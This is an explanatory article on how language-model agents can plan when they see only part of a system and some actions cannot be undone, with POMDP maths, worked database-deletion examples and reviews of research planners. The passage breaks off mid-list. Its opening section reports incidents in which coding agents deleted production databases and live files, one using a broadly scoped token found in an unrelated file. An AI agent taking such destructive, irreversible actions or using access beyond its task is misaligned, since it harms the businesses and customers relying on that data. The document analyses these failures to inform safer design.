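# Planning for language-model agents that cannot see everything and cannot undo everything

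## The problem and the terms needed to state it

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. It reads observations, chooses actions through tools such as a command line or a payment service, reads the results, and chooses again. Developers now give such agents work on live systems such as databases, file stores and customer accounts. This work is hard to plan because the agent sees only part of the system it acts on and cannot undo some of its actions, such as deleting data or sending a message. A standard mathematical model for acting with partial information is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Irreversibility needs no separate model because a POMDP can represent it as a property of certain actions. An incident in April 2026 involved both difficulties.

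### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers depended on, with a single request to Railway, the cloud provider that stored it. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

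The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the steps in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It needed a token, a string of characters that authorises a program's requests, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also authorised deletions across the whole account. The volume held production data, and deleting it took nine seconds.

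Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the two environments shared a volume. Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* also printed the reply. It is weak evidence about what produced the action, because the model wrote it afterwards, on request, and such requests tend to produce plausible stories. But Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives much the same diagnosis: an agent often has a wrong model of the difference between production and staging, or no model of it at all. Crane blames the vendors and Abdelwahab mostly describes how agents behave, as one might expect of each, but they agree on what the agent did.

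When it sent the request, the agent did not know which environment the volume served, how far the token's authority reached, or whether anyone could reverse the deletion. It could have looked up the last of these. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a call to the programming interface deleted the volume at once. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, and pointed to documentation that described the call as permanent.

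Crane restored a three-month-old backup, but more than 30 hours after the deletion he still did not know whether Railway could recover the rest of the data. By 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Railway had recovered the company's data and extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

Similar cases involve other tools and models. After an incident in July 2025, the chief executive of the software platform Replit conceded that its agent "in development deleted data from the production database" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A year later, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database that backups restored only in part. TechRadar's *'I broke something'*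 describes a subtler case, based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. An agent was clearing out a test copy containing 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location. It followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. These are anecdotes, and nobody has counted how often agents delete the right thing, so they are weak evidence of how often the error happens. In these cases, the command worked as designed, but on something other than what the agent's plan assumed.

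### The agent loop

To say where in the agent's work such an error enters, it helps to break the loop into steps. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of the ways agents go wrong, do so roughly as follows:

1. The agent reasons from its goal and its current picture of the environment to a plan for the next action.
2. It turns the plan into something executable, usually a call to a tool.
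3. The environment moves to a new state. In the formal model it also returns a reward, a number that scores the step.
4. The agent perceives part of the new state as an observation.
5. It adds the action and the observation to its memory.
6. It updates its picture of the environment, and the loop starts again.

In the PocketOS case, step 2 went smoothly, but the picture the agent used in step 1 was wrong, and the agent did nothing before the deletion that would have corrected it. Lin and colleagues stress that an agent's errors, unlike a chatbot's false sentence, pass from one step to the next and can end in a real change to the world.

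The reward in step 3 stands for what the agent's user cares about, whether or not the agent receives any signal of it. A deployed agent seldom does. For example, a deletion request returns the same success message whether the agent has removed rubbish or a company's records.

### An example with numbers

The PocketOS case is too tangled to calculate with, so a simpler one will serve from here on. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

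A user asks an agent to delete a stale copy of a database. The agent has an open connection, which points to the copy with probability 0.9 and to production with probability 0.1. Deleting the copy is worth +10, since it frees storage and finishes the task. Deleting production is worth −1,000, and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent can also run a read-only check, worth −1, that looks for recent changes to the data. The check shows "no recent writes" with probability 0.9 if the connection points to the copy, and with probability 0.05 if it points to production. Either result can mislead, because people occasionally write to an old copy and production occasionally goes an hour without writes.

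### The parts of a POMDP

A POMDP describes a task of this kind by listing its parts. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, a proposal for adding explicit probabilities to language-model agents, give the usual list, which applies to the example like this:

| Part | What it specifies | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | Everything about the environment that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent can see it | The connection points to the copy, or to production; later, the database behind it is gone |
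| Actions, A | What the agent can do | Delete, check, do nothing |
| Observations, O | What the agent may see after an action | "No recent writes" or "recent writes" |
| Transition probabilities, T | How likely each next state is, given the present state and the action | Deleting removes whichever database the connection points to; checking changes nothing |
| Observation probabilities, Z | How likely each observation is, given the action and the state it leads to | 0.9 and 0.05 for "no recent writes" |
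| Rewards, R | The value of taking an action in a state | +10, −1,000, 0, and −1 for the check |
| Discount, γ | How much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future | Close to 1, since the task ends within a few steps |
| Initial probabilities, μ₀ | How likely each state is at the start | 0.9 and 0.1 |

"Markov" in the name refers to a condition on the first row, that the next state may depend on the present state and the action but not on how the environment reached the present state. The description of the present state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters. Transitions can be uncertain. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them on because of a network fault.

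A policy is a rule that picks an action given what has happened so far, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. The choice of discount factor γ matters for irreversible actions because a low γ gives less weight to permanent damage. A loss of c at every step forever adds up to c/(1 − γ), which is 100c if γ is 0.99 but only 10c if γ is 0.9.

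### The belief state and how to update it

The agent never sees the state directly. It has only its history, the full record of its past actions and observations. A belief state, worked out from this history, gives the probability of each possible state. In the example, the belief state before any action is 0.9 for the copy and 0.1 for production.

An agent with a belief can value an action by averaging over the states. Deleting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 9 − 100 = −91, far worse than doing nothing. An agent that treated the most likely state as certain would expect +10. The calculation assumes that the 0.9 is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims to which the agent assigns 90% probability are true.

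After each action and observation the belief changes in two steps. The first is prediction. Before looking at the new observation, the agent works out where its action may have taken the environment. For every possible next state s′ it adds up the ways of getting there, each weighted by how likely the starting state s was:

p(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b is the old belief, a is the action, and p is the predicted belief. The second step is correction. The agent multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability that this state would have produced the observation o, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

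b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) p(s′) / Σₓ Z(o | x, a) p(x)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible states x. States that made the observation likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

Suppose the agent runs the check and sees "no recent writes". Checking changes nothing, so prediction leaves the belief at 0.9 for the copy and 0.1 for production. Correction multiplies 0.9 by 0.9 for the copy, which gives 0.81, and 0.1 by 0.05 for production, which gives 0.005. Dividing each by their sum, 0.815, gives about 0.994 for the copy and 0.006 for production. If the check had shown "recent writes", the products would have been 0.09 and 0.095, and the belief would have been about 0.486 for the copy and 0.514 for production. That belief is nearly even, although the evidence points fairly strongly to production, because the agent started out so confident of the copy.

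Omitting prediction gives a wrong belief whenever the state can change between observations, as it can in a running computer system. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier version of their own algorithm omitted it by mistake. Prediction appears to have no effect in this example, but if there were a 5% chance that a colleague's script had switched the connection from the copy to production since the agent last looked, prediction would lower the probability of the copy from 0.9 to 0.855 before any new evidence arrived.

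The belief provably contains everything in the history that is useful for choosing the best action, which makes it what statisticians call a sufficient statistic. Two agents with the same belief face the same decision even if their histories differ, so an optimal policy can treat them alike. We can therefore treat the original problem as a fully visible one in which the state is the belief.

Language-model agents usually do not compute any of this. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe such an agent as a chain of three parts: a routine that writes the history out as text, a model that continues the text, and a parser that extracts an action from the continuation. Two histories that imply the same belief may differ in order or formatting, and the model may then act differently on them. They grant that the history contains at least as much information as the belief, but object that the model has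 to recover the probabilities from raw text at every call, and that in a long task the text may no longer fit into the model's input. Developers can give an agent an explicit belief in several forms, from a written note of its doubts to a table of probabilities kept outside the model.

### Why the two conditions are worse together

In the database example without the check, the agent loses expected value only when it can neither see where its connection points nor undo a deletion. If it could see where the connection pointed, it would delete the copy nine times in ten and do nothing the tenth time, for an expected value of 9, even though deletion is permanent. If it could not see this but could restore a deleted database immediately and without penalty, it would delete, see what it had deleted, and restore production if necessary. The expected value would again be 9. With both difficulties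 present, deleting has an expected value of −91, so the agent does best by doing nothing, which has a value of 0.

The assumption that undoing is instant and harmless is an idealisation. Crane's customers had people arriving to collect cars while their reservations were missing, and a recovery days later did not undo that Saturday's disruption. But undoing can still make a large difference when some harm remains. If a mistaken deletion followed by a restoration causes a total loss of L, deleting at once is worth 9 − 0.1L, which is better than doing nothing as long as L is below 90.

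Partial observability and irreversibility interact because an action that can be undone is also a way to learn. A programmer who does not know what a setting controls will often change it, watch what breaks, and change it back. The agent would learn where its database connection pointed far more reliably by deleting the database than by running the check, because customers would soon complain if it was production. It would update its belief on that observation as on any other, but it would have no action left that could make use of it.

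Permanent actions also make the probabilities harder to estimate, because the agent cannot repeatedly try an action, undo it, and count the results. It has to get figures such as the 0.05 in the example from documentation, rehearsals on test systems, or other people's accidents.

Even what the agent or its user sees afterwards may be wrong. Railway keeps a second set of backups away from its main servers, but Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen. In TechRadar's case, lost files looked available because the version-control system, which keeps old copies of files, could still list thousands of file names after it had lost the contents.

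For planning, an action is irreversible if the agent cannot restore the earlier state with the means and authority it has. The PocketOS deletion was irreversible by that standard, although Railway eventually reversed it. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a smaller accident that also meets the standard. The agent reported that it had deleted the professor's files and not restored them, and asked whether he could get them back from Dropbox, an online storage service. The files were recovered that way, but the agent had deleted them without securing a way to restore them. Other actions are compensable, meaning that the agent cannot erase their effects but can offset them at a bounded cost, as a refund offsets a mistaken charge. The worst outcome for a plan is a dead end, or trap, which is a state from which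 the agent can no longer reach its goal.

In the PocketOS case, the agent was wrong about the volume. The route it used also determined whether the owner would have 48 hours to undo the deletion, a complication the example leaves out. A POMDP can represent this only if its actions include the route and its state includes the provider's deletion rules, which may be as hidden from the agent as the data behind the connection.

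## Describing a task whose possible states cannot be listed

The database example has two states only because its inventor defined it that way. Real tasks don't come with a list of possible states, and the standard methods for solving a POMDP require one. Researchers have tried several substitutes, which differ in how much of the original calculation they keep.

### What a solver needs

A POMDP solver is a program that takes a model of the task and returns a policy. The model must include a list of the states, a probability for every transition and every observation, and a reward for each action in each state. Which of these parts are missing depends on the environment.

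File system commands have documented and mostly predictable effects, which already provide much of the transition table, but the possible states are too many to list. If each of 1,000 files may or may not be needed by some program, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹, and nothing on the disk records which one is correct. A website displays one page and keeps the rest of its state on a server, where other customers change it. Its owner seldom publishes what each button does on the server. In a conversation, the hidden state includes what the other person wants and knows. No table gives the probability that someone with a particular wish will write a particular sentence, although a language model can estimate it roughly.

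None of these environments supplies a reward. The user gives an instruction such as "clean up the old databases", and someone has to turn it into rewards such as +10 and −1,000.

### How hard exact planning is

Planning can be hard even with complete tables. If the agent can see the whole state, a computer can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tables. But Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the agent sees only part of the state. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. No known method solves them in polynomial time, and most theorists doubt that one exists. The paper also shows that unlimited computation in advance would probably not help,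 because the agent would still have no efficient way to follow the optimal policy while acting.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories. An agent with three actions and two possible observations per step has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible histories after ten steps. The best next action may differ between any two of them.

The problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning no algorithm can determine in every case whether a good enough plan exists. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* gives the intuition that a finite set of states still allows infinitely many probability distributions over them, so a planner may have to search infinitely many plans to determine whether any of them works.

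Discounting partly solves this problem. If no reward is larger than R in size, everything after step H is worth at most γᴴR/(1 − γ), so a planner can ignore those steps and solve a finite problem almost as well. But with γ = 0.99 and a possible loss of 1,000, H must reach about 1,150 before this bound falls below 1.

Finding a near-optimal plan is also hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* concludes that fast algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best for some versions of the problem, and cannot for others. Describing the states compactly, for instance by a list of yes-or-no facts, does not help in general either. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, the optimal policy for some very compact descriptions provably takes more than polynomial time to compute.

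These are worst-case results, and many actual problems are much easier. *What makes some POMDP problems easy to approximate?* (Lee, Rong and Hsu, 2007) proves that a planner can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the covering number of the beliefs an agent can reach from its starting point. The covering number is roughly how many sample beliefs are needed for every reachable belief to be close to one of them. The paper lists features that keep this number small, such as facts the agent can see directly and beliefs that rule out most states. In *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning*, the covering number was a far better guide to difficulty than the number of states on several small benchmark problems.

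A decision about a large system can therefore still be easy. The database agent's belief is a single number between 0 and 1, so a handful of sample beliefs covers the range, however many files the server holds.

### A small model of one decision

The easiest substitute is to model one decision and leave out the rest of the system. The modeller starts from the irreversible action and asks which hidden facts could make it a mistake. The PocketOS agent did not know three such facts, about the volume, the token and the chance of recovery. If each fact has two possible values, the model has eight states, few enough to list in a spreadsheet.

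A fact belongs in the state description only if learning it could change the agent's choice. The names of the tables in a database do not affect the value of deleting it, so they do not belong in the description. They may still be useful as observations, since they are evidence of which database it is.

A model like this keeps the probabilities, the expected values and the permanence of the loss. It leaves out whatever the modeller did not think of, and usually any effect beyond the decision itself, such as an audit next month that needs the deleted records. Someone still has to estimate the probabilities, and a new decision may need a new model.

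### Hypotheses written by a language model

A language model can propose the states instead. Tang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Tru-POMDP*, built a planner on this idea for household robots, which receive requests like "prepare the kitchen for a party" in a room full of closed cupboards. Neither the relevant objects nor the user's exact wishes are known beforehand. Their planner works as follows:

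1. The language model reads the request and a description of what is visible. It proposes several sets of objects that might be wanted, each with a confidence score.
2. For each set, it proposes where every object should end up.
3. For each object out of sight, it proposes closed places where the object may be, again with scores.
4. The program multiplies the scores along each path through this tree of guesses and rescales the results to add up to 1. Each path is a full hypothesis about where things are and what the user wants, and the weighted hypotheses form the belief.
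5. A search program simulates possible actions and observations from this belief and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The robot carries out only that action.
6. The program applies the action to every hypothesis and deletes those that contradict what the robot now sees. If the survivors hold less than a set share of the weight, 0.3 in the example given, the language model writes new hypotheses from the full history to make up the missing weight.

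Suppose the model gives a score of 0.6 to "cups and snacks", 0.5 to the cups being in the left cupboard and 0.4 to the snacks being in the drawer. The hypothesis that combines all three then has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12 before rescaling. Calling the language model during the search in step 5 would be slow, so the search instead uses a short program, written once by a language model, that suggests a default action in any simulated situation.

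Tang and colleagues tested Tru-POMDP on 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens, with GPT-4.1 as the language model. They compared it with ReAct, a common method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting on its history. When a task involved three or more unknown objects, ReAct succeeded less than 20% of the time. A fuller description of the domain in the prompt raised this to around 40%, so part of the shortfall came from missing information rather than poor planning. Tru-POMDP did better than both versions of ReAct. It also beat LLM-MCTS, an earlier planner that calls a language model during its search, but LLM-MCTS exceeded the ten-minute limit on every task, so the result is weak evidence of the quality of its choices.

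The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the planner at a time, are more informative. Success fell substantially when the planner kept only the single most likely hypothesis. It fell further when the language model wrote all the hypotheses at once instead of building them up through the tree, so a longer list of possibilities can be worse than one good guess. Success was lowest when the language model was given the belief and chose the action without a search. Designs such as Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine, which also leave the choice to the model, may have the same weakness, although their tasks are different.

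Tru-POMDP still maintains a belief, updates it and looks ahead, but nothing ensures that the weights are calibrated, since they start as a language model's confidence scores. The experiments also relied on the assumptions that the robot sees open areas perfectly and that its actions always work. The tasks contained nothing irreversible: opening the wrong drawer lost the robot 5 points and some travel time, whereas the database agent may be allowed only one wrong guess.

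### A symbolic problem rebuilt at every step

Another approach searches for a plan without using probabilities. A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a fully described starting point to a goal. Its input is usually written in a language called PDDL and has two parts. The domain defines what each action requires and changes, and the problem lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. The problem has to be closed, meaning that the planner can use only the objects and facts listed in it.

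Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *MemPlan*, keep the domain fixed and write a new closed problem at every step. A small language model, trained beforehand for the purpose, turns each text observation into facts. If the goal requires something the agent has not found, the program adds a placeholder for it and a list of candidates. In a cooking game, for example, the planner worked with an "unknown grill" until the agent found that the game called it a BBQ. The planner can include an action that checks a candidate, at a cost of

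1 + 10 × max(0, 0.5 − relevance), adjusted to a whole number,

where relevance is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the candidate fits the goal and what the agent remembers. Checking a candidate with relevance 0.5 or more costs 1, and checking one with relevance 0.2 costs 4, so the planner tends to try likely candidates first. If a check fails, the program excludes that candidate from later problems. The agent carries out the first action of each plan, reads the result and plans again.

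On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, MemPlan completed all 134 episodes in an average of 6.9 steps. ReAct with GPT-5.1 completed 98.5% in 10.9 steps. Both success rates are close to the maximum, so the difference in steps matters more. The success gap was wider on Robotouille, a cooking benchmark, when actions had delayed effects, at 41.3% against 24.7%. In Song and Hoehndorf's ablations on seven text games, removing placeholders lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.27 because plans could not include objects the agent had not seen. Removing the record of failed checks lowered it to 0.64, and the agent kept repeating those checks. Giving all candidates the same cost left the score at 1.00 but raised the average length from 31 steps to 38.

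This method does not keep track of degrees of belief. In the database example, such a planner would create a placeholder for the stale copy, take the open connection as a candidate, and run the check. After "no recent writes", it would record as a fact that the connection points to the copy, and then plan the deletion. It would no longer account for the remaining 0.6% chance that the connection points to production. The cost of checking a candidate also does not depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Song and Hoehndorf point out that the opposite error is possible too, since a program that misreads a message as a failed check may permanently exclude the right candidate. They suggest lowering a doubtful candidate's priority instead.

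### Action models learned from records

MemPlan also needs someone to write the domain. For the text games, Song and Hoehndorf had GPT-5.1 draft the domain files. Five of the seven were valid on the first attempt, and the other two were valid after a round of error messages. But a valid file can still describe the system incorrectly, and an agent on a company's servers may have no reliable rules to start from. An alternative is to learn an action model, which specifies what each action requires and changes, from records of past actions.

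Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, did this from sequences of images in simulated puzzles and transport tasks. Their program, NeSyAM, sees each action, an image of the situation before it, and a full description of the final state. In some experiments they masked parts of every image except the first. For each pair of an action and a fact, the program learns the probabilities of four roles:

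- N: the action has nothing to do with the fact.
- P: the action requires the fact and leaves it true.
- A: the action makes the fact true.
- D: the action requires the fact and makes it false.

If the fact is true beforehand, role A is impossible in the model, so the probability that the fact is still true afterwards is (N + P)/(N + P + D). Suppose that, midway through learning, the program assigns the pair "delete" and "the data exists" the probabilities N = 0.2, P = 0.1, A = 0.1 and D = 0.6. The predicted probability that the data survives a deletion is then 0.3/0.9, or one third. By carrying such predictions from step to step, the program can infer facts that a masked image does not show.

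Across six domains, 90 of the 191 possible pairs had a role other than N. NeSyAM recovered all 90 from complete images and about 88 when Kikaj and colleagues masked random regions. ROSAME-I, an earlier program, recovered 87 from complete images and about 61 from masked ones. But NeSyAM often gave a role to facts that had nothing to do with the action, so from complete images it got only about 118 of all 191 pairs right, compared with 183 for ROSAME-I.

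Kikaj and colleagues trace these errors to the data. A record of successful actions shows what was true when an action worked, but not what had to be true. For example, a log of 500 successful deletions might show a recent backup before and after every one. That log is equally consistent with a system that requires a backup and one that ignores backups. An agent that learned from the log that a backup is required might take an accepted deletion as proof that a backup exists. Failed attempts and deletions without a backup would settle the question, but nobody wants to collect those cases on a live system.

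Learned action models therefore replace a hand-written domain with an estimate, and someone still has to choose which facts to track. The experimental settings also differ from servers and websites. Other researchers learn from partial records of facts, which are closer than images to what a server log contains.

### Doing without hidden states

A more radical substitute describes the agent's situation only in terms of what it can do and observe. Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced this approach, called predictive state representations, in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001). The basic unit is a test, a sequence of future actions and observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. The predictions for a suitable small set of tests, called core tests, are enough to calculate the prediction for any other test.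 Littman, Sutton and Singh proved that a POMDP with n states never needs more than n core tests when every other prediction is a weighted sum of the core ones.

After the agent takes action a and sees observation o, the prediction for each core test q becomes

p(q | h, a, o) = p(a, o, q | h) / p(a, o | h),

where h is the history so far and "a, o, q" is the longer test that begins with a and o and continues with q. In the database example, the prediction that a check will show "no recent writes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815. Someone who knows the check's error rates can recover the belief from this number, since (0.815 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 0.9. The prediction carries the same information without naming a hidden state.

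The advantage is that an agent can learn the predictions from experience by comparing them with what it observes. But it cannot use repeated trials to learn the probability of the test that matters most, "delete the database, then hear complaints from customers", because the deletion is permanent. The same limit applies to any probability that depends on a permanent action.

Approximate information states relax the requirement further. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) develop them in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observed Systems*. The agent compresses its history into a summary, which has to meet two conditions. It must predict the expected reward of every action to within ε, and it must predict the next summary to within δ, on a chosen measure of distance between probability distributions. An agent that plans as though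 the summary were the state then loses at most

2(ε + γκδ)/(1 − γ)

compared with the best possible policy. Here κ reflects how sharply the value of the situation varies from one summary to another.

The formula implies that a summary must keep any detail on which a permanent action depends. Suppose an agent's notes say "checked the database for recent writes" but omit the result. Deleting is worth about +4 if the check showed no recent writes and about −509 if it showed some. No single prediction is within 256 of both, so ε is at least 256 and the guarantee is too loose to be useful. A developer takes this risk whenever a language model shortens an overlong history, because the summary may read well and still lack such a detail.

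Most language-model agents act on the history, or as much of it as fits into the model's input. This requires no list of possible states and discards nothing until the history outgrows the input, but in general it doesn't guarantee a good choice of action. Theory supports relying on recent history when every observation provides enough information about the hidden state. That condition fails if the only sign that a connection leads to production appeared 200 steps ago, or if no sign appears until after the deletion.

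### When the truth is not on the list

All these methods can fail when the truth is not among the possibilities they consider. A modeller may omit a state, a language model may not generate the right hypothesis, and a learned action model cannot include a fact that nobody chose to track. Tang and colleagues note that LLM-MCTS, which works from a fixed set of objects, can never complete a task whose true targets are outside that set. A history-based agent has no explicit list of possibilities, but it may write an assumption into its notes and later treat it as a fact.

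Because of this omission, Bayesian updating can make the agent confident in a wrong answer. Suppose that the agent's connection leads to an archive of signed contracts, rather than to the copy or production, and that nobody has edited the archive for a year. The check keeps returning "no recent writes". If the errors of separate checks are independent, each result multiplies the odds of the copy against production by 0.9/0.05 = 18. The odds start at 9 to 1 and reach 52,488 to 1 after three checks. The agent has correctly ruled out production, but it is 99.998% sure of the copy and expects nearly +10 from deleting the contracts.

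One remedy is to reserve some probability for "neither". Suppose that the agent gives it 0.05 and scales the other two down to 0.855 and 0.095. The new state needs an observation probability and a reward as well. Say that an unlisted database shows "no recent writes" with probability 0.9, because many databases are quiet, and that deleting it is worth −1,000. The belief then develops like this:

| Evidence so far | Copy | Production | Neither |
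|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| One check, no recent writes | 0.939 | 0.006 | 0.055 |
| Three checks, no recent writes | 0.945 | 0.00002 | 0.055 |
| One check, then unfamiliar table names | 0.362 | 0.002 | 0.636 |

More checks do not reduce the probability of "neither", because they give the same result for an idle archive as for an idle copy. After three checks, deleting has an expected value of about −46, so the agent should leave the database alone or find a different kind of evidence.

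In the last row, the agent looks at the tables after one check and finds unexpected names. Suppose the probability of finding such names is 0.01 if this is the copy, 0.01 if it is production and 0.3 if it is anything else. With a two-state model, the agent's belief would not change, because the names are equally unlikely in both states, and dividing by the total hides how unlikely they are. With the reserve included, "neither" becomes the most likely explanation.

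Tru-POMDP uses the same signal to decide when to generate new hypotheses. When an observation contradicts most of the listed hypotheses, little total weight remains, and the program prompts the language model for more hypotheses. This would help with the unfamiliar tables but not with the quiet archive, because the copy hypothesis predicts every observation well.

The probabilities assigned to "neither" matter a good deal. An agent that knew nothing about unlisted databases might give them a 50% chance of showing "no recent writes". Four checks would then shrink "neither" from 5% to about 0.6% and bring the estimated value of deletion to about +4, before any deduction for the checks. The agent would dismiss the danger because of evidence that has no bearing on it. It is better to base the reserve on experience. If the true state was unlisted in 4 of 200 past tasks, 2% is a reasonable starting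 value.

### Using the model or only its notation

Many papers on language-model agents define a POMDP, but some never calculate with it. Tang and colleagues do, using a program that stores weighted hypotheses, updates them and searches over the results. Chattopadhayay and Halder also calculate with theirs, but they assume that someone supplies the transition and observation probabilities. Lin and colleagues instead use the notation in their survey to sort errors by where they enter the loop. This is useful, but it gives no evidence that an agent plans better with a belief.

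*Sparsity Is Necessary* (Majumdar, 2026) uses a POMDP in its theoretical analysis. The agent chooses among a very large number of tools based on a compressed history, which might come from a language model or a conventional filter. The performance guarantee worsens by an amount proportional to the error between this compression and the true belief. The result also assumes that small changes in how the agent scores its tools cause only proportionally small changes in value. If the catalogue includes a deletion tool, a slightly higher chance of choosing it can greatly reduce value, so the constant of proportionality is large and the guarantee is weak.

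A reader can tell which kind of paper it is by checking whether the software uses the observation probabilities. If it doesn't, the agent is choosing actions from text, and its results are evidence about prompting. Chattopadhayay and Halder make the related point that step-by-step reasoning, reflection and scratchpads change the text the model works from, but the agent is still a rule that maps histories to actions.

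### When a model is worth building

A model adds little when the agent can undo its action quickly and with little effort. It is worth considering when a mistake would be large and permanent, and someone can name the hidden facts that would make the action a mistake.

The next step is to find the probability of a mistake at which the decision changes. In the database example, deleting is better than doing nothing only if the chance of being wrong is below 10/1,010, or about 1%. In the two-state model, that chance is 0.6% after one reassuring check, which favours deleting. But if the agent had initially assigned a probability of even 0.5% to "neither", under the same assumptions as before, the chance would be about 1.2% and the decision would reverse.

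The probabilities only need to be accurate enough to show whether the chance of a mistake is above or below the threshold. If everyone involved would estimate that chance at between 3% and 20%, a rough model is enough to rule out the deletion. If their estimates range from 0.1% to 5%, a more elaborate model built on the same guesses will not settle whether to delete, and the agent needs a new observation or an answer from someone who knows where the connection leads.

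## Keeping track of what is hidden

In the database example, deleting is worth the risk only if the chance of affecting production is below about 1%. To apply such a threshold, the agent must keep an estimate of that chance across steps and update it after each new observation. Developers store the estimate in one of four main forms: the raw history, a free-text summary, a list of claims with certainty labels, or a probability distribution computed by a separate program.

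### One check, recorded in four forms

A "no recent writes" result is 18 times as likely from the copy as from production, so one such result lowers the probability of production from 10% to 0.61%. The expected value of deleting then rises from −91 to about +3.8.

After this check, the agent might hold the following:

| Form | What the agent holds | How the next observation changes it |
|---|---|---|
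| Raw history | The command and its output, after everything that came before | A program adds the new text at the end |
| Free-text summary | "Checked the connection. It points to the stale copy." | The language model rewrites the summary |
| Claims with labels | "The connection almost certainly points to the copy." | The language model revises the claims and their labels |
| Distribution outside the model | Copy 0.9939, production 0.0061 | A program applies Bayes' rule |

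The summary states a likely fact as certain. The label keeps some of the doubt, but "almost certainly" could mean a 0.6% or a 3% chance of error, and the agent should delete only if it is 0.6%. Only the distribution contains the figure the agent needs to decide. A language model could work out that figure from the raw history at every call, if the history includes the starting probabilities and the check's error rates.

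### The raw history

Keeping the raw history takes no effort, but the model has to read more text at every step. If the fixed instructions take c tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) and each step adds ℓ more, a task of T steps involves reading

cT + ℓT(T − 1)/2

tokens in total. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and 500 per step, 100 steps come to about 2.6 million tokens. An agent that read the same instructions and a fixed 1,000-token summary would need 200,000, plus whatever it takes to write the summaries.

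Until the history outgrows the model's input, the model can see all of it, so any failure before then lies in how the model uses it. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing seven language models 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and recording the probability that each model gave to heads after every flip. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the exact answer after n heads in t flips is (1 + n)/(2 + t), so 8 heads in 10 flips should give 0.75. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. Some small models also gave visibly different answers when they received all the flips in one prompt instead of one per turn.

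The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. They are older than the models behind current agents, so the size of the errors may have changed. For permanent actions, overreacting to reassuring evidence is the more dangerous error because it makes a moderately informative check look conclusive. In a second task, the larger models became better at inferring what type of film viewer a user was, but their predictions of the user's next rating did not reliably improve, so an agent can have a reasonable belief and still not use it.

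Models seem to update their beliefs less accurately as tasks get longer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' belief changes with exact Bayesian ones in games where players lack some of the information. The models' changes drifted further from the Bayesian ones as the games went on. In the early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule more closely than the beliefs they put into words. This is a reason to be cautious about summaries and labelled claims, which both depend on a model writing down what it believes.

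### Belief inertia

Agents sometimes ignore clear evidence. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) describe a household agent that sees a knife on a countertop, reasons that it still needs to find a knife, and goes to search for one. They attribute such cases to belief inertia, the tendency to keep an earlier belief despite new evidence.

To test this, the researchers collected 100 cases in which agents doing ALFWorld's household tasks ignored what they had observed. Some agents had learned by imitating example runs and others by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. For each case, the researchers wrote a yes-or-no question about the fact the agent had ignored, such as whether a key was in a box. They added the question to the agent's history and compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word. They subtracted the same comparison made with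 an empty history to remove any general preference for one answer.

The researchers asked each question at three points:

1. Before the action that produced the observation, the agents had no strong belief either way.
2. After the action but before its result, they had a strong and wrong belief.
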